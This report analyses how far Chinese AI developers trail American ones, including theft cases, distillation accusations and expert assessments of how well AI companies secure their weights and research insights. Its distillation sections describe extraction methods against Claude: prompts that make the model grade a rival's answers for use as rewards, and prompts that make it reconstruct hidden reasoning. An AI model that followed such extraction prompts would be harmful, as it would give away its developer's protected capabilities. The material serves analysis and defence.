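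The cyber gap had narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured open models as 6 to 10 months behind for most of the year. AISI does not assume that the narrowing will continue. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was well below the latest frontier models.

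Public benchmarks may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* finds the same general trend on public and private tests, but the gap is nearly twice as large on the private ones. Some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy will score lower than the original. CAISI and AISI also avoided the Chinese developers' own services, but CAISI checked its copies by reproducing some of the developers' published scores.

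Developers in both countries tend to report higher scores than independent testers find. SPAR (2026), a research project, compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent results and found that the developers' figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. This is consistent with CAISI's findings about DeepSeek, because a developer can report every score as honestly as its competitors do and still choose the tests on which its model does best. SPAR also found that the measured gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

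### The figures for autumn 2026

The latest estimates differ on whether China is catching up. At the start of October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Epoch estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model in cyber tasks, lagged by six to seven months.

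A percentage gap in scores cannot be converted into a lead in months. Bloomberg's 3% figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. If the leading models have all reached the low 80s, a difference of 2.3 points could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year. The gap also looks much larger when measured by points lost, since DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more than Anthropic's. Only 3 of the top 15 models on the list were Chinese.

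Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a September study of how well models understand photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. At that rate, a seven-month lag could mean a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

By late November, Tom's Hardware thought the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. It started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and expected tighter controls on rented chips and distillation to lengthen the lag. The forecast depends on how well those controls work. The wide gap on the Intelligence Index at that time was partly due to an October revision, which added tests that did not favour Chinese models.

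The best-supported estimate for the second half of 2026 is that the leading Chinese models trail released American ones by about six or seven months. Four months is defensible for short cyber tasks or with generous rules about ties, and eight or nine months is defensible for secret tests and long tasks. Qian observes that many people still describe China as about to catch up, partly because they mix the capability of its best models with other matters, such as its resources and ambitions.

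### The cost of catching up

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The threefold yearly improvement in methods cited earlier is an estimate of this rate. A follower's progress can look much faster than that or about the same, depending on which models one compares.

Epoch's data include rough estimates of training compute. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth as much as GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier, and scored 7 points higher on the index. This implies that the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell at least 2.9-fold a year. DeepSeek's updated R1, from May 2025, matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall several thousandfold in a year, which is absurd. DeepSeek was probably already training more efficiently when Anthropic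 built its model, so the ratio mostly reflects a difference between the companies rather than three months of progress.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of algorithms. A follower may have better data, including answers from a stronger model. The estimates, like DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, also leave out earlier experiments.

Chinese companies have to economise on compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In the earlier arithmetic, a tenfold deficit alone set a programme back about ten months, which is more than most measurements of the actual lag. The measured lag is probably shorter both because these companies recover several months by learning from the leaders and because the benchmarks make them look closer than they are.

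### Unreleased models and unknown routes

Every comparison depends on what companies choose to disclose. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021. The real gap between DeepMind and OpenAI was closer to a year, even allowing for OpenAI's delay of about four months in publishing GPT-3, but based on publication dates it would have appeared to be 19 months.

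Epoch warns that today's leaders also keep back some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while a Chinese company releases its own at once, a measured lag of six months means an actual lag of ten. If both wait equally long, the measured lag is accurate. A state programme that published nothing would not appear in these figures.

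The size of a gap is also weak evidence of its cause. Mahmood argued in testimony to Congress (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026) that independent innovation would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models so consistently a few months behind, whereas distillation would do so naturally. But the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Gan's formula for a follower's long-run lag also implies that any source of knowledge produces a steady gap if it shrinks as the follower gets closer to the leader. Such sources include published papers, recruits and rival products.

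Two programmes that are both six months behind the leader could have identical benchmark scores, even if one has read the leader's papers and tried its products while the other has stolen its training code every year.

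## Recorded theft and extraction from AI companies

Court files, company disclosures and government accusations are more direct evidence of what has passed between AI projects than benchmark scores are, but some are much stronger than others.

| What got out | Main case | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Designs for AI chips and clusters | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | Jury verdict for theft of trade secrets, under appeal |
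| Research secrets | Intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | Reported breach; benefit to rivals unknown |
| Training data | Break-in at the data supplier Mercor, 2026 | Reported breach; benefit to rivals unknown |
| Model outputs | Distillation by Chinese developers | Accusations by American companies and agencies; partial support from Chinese documents |
| Model weights | Leak of Meta's first Llama model, 2023 | Well documented, but not a state theft |

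### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal account. The files covered Google's own AI chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* These were plans for the systems used to train models, so a thief would still have had to build the systems and train a model on them. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files in a 2025 indictment, and their evidence at trial covered over 2,000 pages.

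Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young company in China, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned the company's experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that Ding had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem that he was at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

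In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, while theft of trade secrets does not. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give it any secrets. Ding did apply to a government-backed talent programme late in 2023, but he had stopped uploading files by then.

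On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

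The verdict establishes that Ding stole the secrets, but not that a rival gained time from them. Chip designs are hard to use without a factory able to make the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most such factories. The cluster software would have been easier to adapt, since a company could rewrite it for whatever chips it had.

The American government has nevertheless treated the theft as a matter of national importance. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. It did so under a law against trade-secret theft. Washington had first used that law in February, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The State Department alleges that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital.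 The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested. KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as replying that the country's AI achievements have "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'".

### Breaches, leaks and lawsuits

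Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described two other thefts in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). In one, she says, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from The New York Times.

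The second theft was from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Hackers took four terabytes in the spring of 2026, and Toner thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models. A thief who breaks into a shared supplier may get material that several developers paid for, without attacking any of them.

American companies also accuse each other of stealing trade secrets. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber over about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million, so no jury decided whether it had used Waymo's secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and a month later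 it sued OpenAI itself.

Model weights have leaked too. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. The leak confirms that people who obtain a model's weights need little knowledge to use them. It is weaker evidence of how easily someone could steal a leading model, because Meta had already shared the weights widely and Llama was not the most capable model of its time.

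No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. None of the thefts in Toner's testimony involved such weights, and in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese developers of collecting models' answers, not of copying weights.

The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that no state has committed such a theft. If victims noticed half of all such thefts and disclosed half of those they noticed, each theft would have a 75% chance of staying out of the public record. For two independent thefts, the chance that both stayed out would be 56%.

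### How one model learns from another

Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. If the teacher thinks a photograph is 70% likely to show a wolf, 25% a dog and 5% a cat, it conveys more than the label "wolf" would. Training reduces the student's loss,

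loss = −Σ pᵢ × ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to answer i, and qᵢ the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Customers of a commercial language model usually see only the text it produces. A developer can still train a student model on that text by adjusting the student to make each word more likely. Toner describes this as one of the main uses of distillation today. It replaces some of the expensive work of finding or writing good examples.

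A rival can extract grades and training tasks from a model as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that made its model Claude grade answers against a rubric. When Claude grades attempts by the rival's model, the rival can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Other prompts produced tens of thousands of new tasks for training.

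DeepSeek allegedly also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This would give DeepSeek worked solutions for training its own model, even if Claude's original chain of thought was hidden. The reconstruction might differ from how Claude had reached the answer, but plausible reasoning that leads to a correct answer can still be useful for training.

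### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic publicly alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding (writing software over many steps) and use of tools |
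| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and rewriting politically sensitive answers |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for less than 1%.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence. It traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

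The evidence is detailed, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic described the account data without publishing them. The volume of distillation is harder to establish than who the users were. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with other customers' requests, so Anthropic had to judge which exchanges were meant for training.

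OpenAI made a similar complaint in the same month, telling a House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", some using new methods of concealment (Defense One, 2026). Google also disclosed distillation attempts. The complaints support one another to some extent, but they are not wholly independent because the companies share information about such attacks.

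The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He named no company, and promised that the White House would share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

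The most sweeping accusations came in September from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

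The advisory bases its claim that distillation is the core of the companies' progress on the scale and sophistication of their campaigns, which is weak evidence. A company can spend heavily on collecting a rival's answers and still make most of its progress through other work. Showing that distillation is the core would require an estimate of how much worse the models would have been without it, and the advisory doesn't include one.

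Some details in the advisory are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models and might have used GPT-5's answers for a newer version, but not within the dates given. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude's coding tool for its own software development. That might have broken Anthropic's rules, but using Claude to fix a program isn't necessarily distillation.

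The broader claim that Chinese developers train on American models' answers has better support, because some of the evidence comes from China. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which describe researchers collecting answers from American models, companies selling software to automate the work, and officials encouraging the practice. Most of this work involves smaller models for industry, so the review confirms that distillation is common but doesn't show how much the best Chinese models benefited from it.

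At least one company outside China has also distilled a competitor's models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

### Replies and countermeasures

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September its spokesperson called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and attributes them to architectural changes.

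Chinese officials were milder in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique. They were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The two governments disagree partly about what counts as theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but collecting a model's answers in violation of the provider's terms of use is a breach of contract. Toner adds that recreating a competitor's training data in this way could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. An accusation of "theft" can therefore mean anything from breaking a website's rules to copying confidential files, as Ding did.

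The agencies recommend that companies interfere with suspicious accounts as well as block them. A company could vary its answers, shorten the reasoning it displays or route a suspected distiller to a weaker model without telling it. A distiller that is blocked knows to open another account, but one that receives slightly worse answers may train on them. Honest customers whom the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers too, and Toner warns that such measures will hinder some legitimate use.

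*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history in ways that helped them extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI has said it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning and linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot.

The government has been slower to punish the companies. In April a House committee approved a bill that would require a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to put distillers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign organisations. By mid-October the government had added none of the accused developers to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou.

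It has since restricted their access to chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do this need permission to continue after 17 February 2027.

### How much distillation can transfer

DeepSeek's open experiments in distilling R1 provide a useful estimate. For its R1 paper, the company trained Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It separately trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning alone.

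| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

In mathematics, for example, distillation gained 25.6 of the 32.8 points that separated the undistilled model from R1. This is a large gain for a method that required only generating the examples and a modest amount of training. Of the alleged campaigns, MiniMax's collected about 16 times as many examples (13 million exchanges with Claude), while DeepSeek's collected less than a fifth as many (150,000).

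The experiment probably overstates how well an outsider could distil a closed model, since DeepSeek could use all of R1's written reasoning and choose the best examples. A company that wants Claude's skills has to work around hidden reasoning and blocked accounts. On the other hand, a larger student model might have retained more than the 32-billion-parameter one did. The tests also cover skills that are easy to check, and success on them doesn't show that a student would match its teacher on weeks of unfamiliar work.

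The student also has to be a capable model before distillation begins. Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens of text, then refine it in post-training, which is when they usually use distillation. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint averaged 2,000 tokens each, they contained 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. A strong model's answers are more useful for training, per token, than ordinary web pages, but these exchanges can't have replaced pretraining.

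The timing of Kimi K3's development supports a similar conclusion. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, and British and American government testers were already assessing K3 in July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last weeks of post-training, but it could hardly have used them in pretraining or to design the model. A new architecture could therefore have improved K3, as Moonshot claims, even if the allegation is true.

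American officials accept that distilled models are inferior. Kratsios acknowledged in his memorandum that foreign actors can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation and instead make similar ones to sell at lower prices, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the copies appear to match the originals, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If both claims are right, distillation would raise public benchmark scores more than general ability, which could help explain why Chinese models do worse on private tests.

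Once the weights of a model trained by distillation are public, the distilled skill can spread further. Another company can fine-tune that model or train on its answers without opening an account with Anthropic. Measures against the first distiller don't stop this second step, which also makes it hard to trace how much distillation contributed in total.

### How much of China's position theft explains

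Toner agrees with the agencies that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, but she doubts it is the main reason they are so close behind. She thinks several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much, and she warns Congress not to assume that Chinese advances come only from theft. Just Security, which favours sanctions, also concedes that the public record does not yet show how important distillation is to any particular company.

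The difference between these views is large when expressed in months. In Gan's formula for a follower's long-run lag, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads doubles the lag. Suppose the lag is six months, and distillation supplies a share s of the knowledge that the follower gets from the leader. Without distillation, the lag would be

6 / (1 − s)

If distillation supplies a quarter of that knowledge, stopping it would lengthen the lag to 8 months. The lag would be 12 months if distillation supplies half, and 24 months if it supplies three-quarters. These figures assume that the follower changes nothing else. In practice, it would probably write more of its own training examples and hire more people, so the lag would grow by less.

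The available evidence suggests that distillation accounts for a fairly small share of the strongest companies' progress. DeepSeek, for example, appears not to have needed OpenAI's reasoning examples to train R1. A few billion tokens of another model's answers also can't provide the advantages of pretraining and new architectures. Distillation could still explain much of how quickly these companies add particular skills, such as agentic coding, after an American model has them.

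Reliance on distillation may also slow a follower's own research, as espionage seems to have done in East Germany. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help build a bilingual training set of 10,750 examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs, according to The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

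The public record is a poor guide to how much other kinds of theft have contributed, and the best-documented methods may not be the ones that have transferred the most technology. Distillation leaves a record of millions of requests on the victim's servers, while an engineer who remembers a training method leaves none. Ding kept uploading files for nearly a year without being stopped. A state that had stolen an important insight would have good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovered the theft might prefer not to alarm its customers and investors.

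The accusers have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported controls on chip exports. In the same post, it argues that rapid Chinese progress isn't evidence against those controls, because the progress depends in significant part on American models. OpenAI also loses business to cheaper Chinese rivals. The White House memorandum and the September advisory each came out within weeks of a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, when an accusation might be useful in negotiations. China's government and companies have an equally strong interest in presenting their progress as home-grown. These motives don't show that any claim is false, but they are a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check, such as the R1 experiments and the Chinese documents.

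The American countermeasures may provide a better test. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report of 26 November that Zhipu's next flagship model was behind schedule and might not appear until 2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But if Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it, because companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months as the government restricted chips.

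Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects that defences against distillation will soon slow the smaller updates that companies produce through post-training, while the loss of computing power will mainly delay flagship models that need a large new pretraining run. If only the flagship models are delayed, Chinese developers probably depended less on distillation than the agencies claim.

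## Expert assessments of whether AI companies can keep their secrets

The public record contains little about undetected thefts from AI companies. In two studies, RAND researchers instead asked security experts what different attackers could do and what a company would need to stop them.

### Five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can spend on one operation. Each class has a matching security level, which is roughly the protection that would probably defeat attackers in that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) kept the five classes but worked out what each level would require to protect algorithmic insights.

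| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation, at most | Examples of added protection for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Monitoring of key devices and networks |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted devices, staff training, informal need-to-know rules |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
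| 4 | Leading cyber powers, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Leading cyber powers, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, work only at approved sites, living quarters on site |

Insiders belong to the third class because they already have access, even though they have far less money than a crime syndicate.

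The levels describe protection against a single operation, but a state can try more than once. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 fourth-class operations a year. If 20 of these targeted a company whose defences stop 95% of such operations, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%.

Weights are easier to guard than insights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes and can stay on a few servers, whereas insights are spread across code, messages, documents and people's memories. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways an attacker could obtain weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for insights, including six new ones, most of which involve people and their surroundings, such as former employees or staff who reveal something in conversation.

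The experts rated human sources and weaknesses in staff management as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Some need little skill because they depend on the company's own mistakes. A company's AI tools can also leak insights internally. For example, a coding assistant with access to all the code might show a researcher material from a project she has no permission to see.

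The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means letting people see only the secrets their work requires. It limits how much a spy can take but does not make a spy less likely. Suppose 200 researchers each have a 0.5% chance of being a spy. The chance that at least one is a spy is 63%, and if every researcher knows every secret, the chance of losing them all is also 63%. If the company instead splits the researchers into ten groups of 20, each with a tenth of the secrets, any one group has a 9.5% chance of containing a spy, so the expected share of secrets lost falls from 63% to 9.5%.

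This compartmentalization works badly if one group holds the only idea that matters. It is also awkward for AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider particularly hard for AI researchers to follow.

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and many defence contractors already work under something like level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change researchers' daily work, could take years to prepare, and might need government help, for instance with vetting staff. Experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether some of the physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against states.

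### How far to trust the ratings

RAND's 2024 study used interviews with 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six in government national security. The 2026 study used a 20-person workshop in May 2025 and individual interviews with eight experts. Only one of the 20 workshop participants was an expert in AI research, so the ratings are better evidence of how spies and hackers operate than of which insights would help a rival most.

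Small differences between the ratings mean little. Participants in the 2026 study rated each route feasible or not feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If 12 of 20 randomly chosen people call a route feasible, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. These experts were not a random sample, and those who met in person could influence one another. In the 2024 study, most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages.

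The 2024 scores also estimate just the chance that a single operation using a given route would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. The risk that a particular AI company will lose its secrets depends on its actual defences and on how many states try to get past them.

Experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do, and their estimates are hard to check against actual attacks. Many of the national security experts in the 2024 study said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on publicly known attacks would therefore be too low. The most reliable finding is probably that insiders are a serious risk, because experts in both studies agreed on it despite their different backgrounds.

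### How long a secret stays valuable

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight gives its owner an advantage. That advantage ends when a better technique replaces the insight or someone else discovers it independently, and security cannot prevent either.

The exponential model from the earlier theft example also shows how security extends the owner's lead. If a rival needs an average of T months to find an insight and an average of S months to steal it, and can use it immediately, the owner has it to itself for an average of T × S / (T + S) months.

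| Average time to rediscovery | Theft takes 12 months on average | Theft takes 60 months on average | Theft is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 12 months | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 48 months | 9.6 | 26.7 | 48 |

If a rival would find the insight in three months anyway, perfect security gives the owner only about 18 more days. But making theft take five times as long gives the owner another 17 months if rediscovery takes four years. Strict protection is therefore best suited to insights that few others could find, such as those that show up only in very expensive training runs.

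A company cannot wait for such an insight before it starts building defences. Level 5 facilities may take years to build, and by then many of today's insights will be obsolete or widely known. The facilities may still be worth building, because a well-placed spy can steal each new insight as it appears, and removing that spy protects all the later ones.

How long a secret stays valuable also affects whether weights or algorithmic insights need protection first. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argued that losing GPT-4's weights would hardly matter in the long run, but that companies were already developing the algorithmic secrets behind AGI. On that view, a company that waits until it has AGI to improve its security may protect the model's weights but have already lost many of the methods used to build it.

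### The AI 2027 security forecast

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate how much any theft would matter. They cite a more quantitative forecast, Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), which assigned dates to RAND's security levels. It supplements AI 2027, a fictional scenario of a race between an American and a Chinese AI project.

Dean gives separate levels for weights and secrets. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing them in under two months. For secrets, it must have a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes from the past month. A kilobyte is about as much text as a long paragraph. Dean writes that stealing secrets requires about a million times less data than stealing weights, but his figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes imply a ratio of two billion.

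His estimates for the leading American company are:

| Date | Weights level | Secrets level | Staff with broad access to secrets | Compromised staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

Dean starts from a rate of 0.5% for compromised staff, meaning spies and people who leak under coercion. He considers this roughly right for the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. The rate among all the project's employees was lower, as one would expect if the spies were concentrated near the most valuable work. But the 0.5% figure comes from a single project, and many of its spies acted out of sympathy with communism.

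The last row is the most doubtful. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, there is a 61% chance that nobody in a group of 100 is compromised. At 1%, the peak rate in Dean's table, that chance falls to 37%. The forecast is also inconsistent about the date, since Dean's text puts level 5 security for secrets in 2028, after several more months of work.

The rapid improvement during 2027 depends on three assumptions: that AI automates so much research that few people at the company need access to its secrets, that superhuman AI helps monitor those people, and that the government steps in after China steals a model.

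Dean based some of his estimates partly on anonymous polls at security workshops. In a November 2024 poll, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach level 5 for its weights without government assistance and a legal requirement or strong incentive. People who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried about theft than other experts.

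A poll of about ten people in January 2025 gave much less support to the assumption that the government would act quickly. On average, respondents gave a 47% chance that it would discover a theft of weights in 2027 within a month, and a 33% chance that it would raise security to level 5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a highly capable model. Together these answers imply about a 15% chance of both. Dean assumed that the government would discover the theft within a month, but allowed 12 months to reach level 5. He acknowledged adjusting several poll results to fit the scenario's faster progress, so his dates for late 2027 describe what could happen in that scenario, not the most likely outcome.

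### What companies say about their own security

Outsiders have estimated how well AI companies protect their model weights. Dean guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic were at security level 2 in December 2024 and that Google might be at level 3. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* similarly puts most developers at level 2 or 3, and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development.

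Anthropic's public safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, is less precise and does not give a RAND level. Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but adds that it can't guarantee how well its defences will work against future attackers. This aim sounds closest to RAND's level 3, where Dean expected a leading company to be by the end of 2026, but it covers only weights, not insights.

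According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic no longer commits to reaching Level 4 alone and now treats it as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, arguing that some such commitments make sense only if competitors match them. It did not weaken its existing protections. AI Lab Watch, which is critical of AI companies' plans, had warned that the companies would probably abandon costly security measures, and pointed out that all of their safety policies explicitly allowed this.

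In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme protection, including isolated networks, to find out how much productivity it would lose. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic hopes to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027. But it thinks its AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in AI and other fields as early as the beginning of that year. If both dates are right, Anthropic will have a system well worth stealing months before it finishes strengthening its defences.

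### How AI changes the contest

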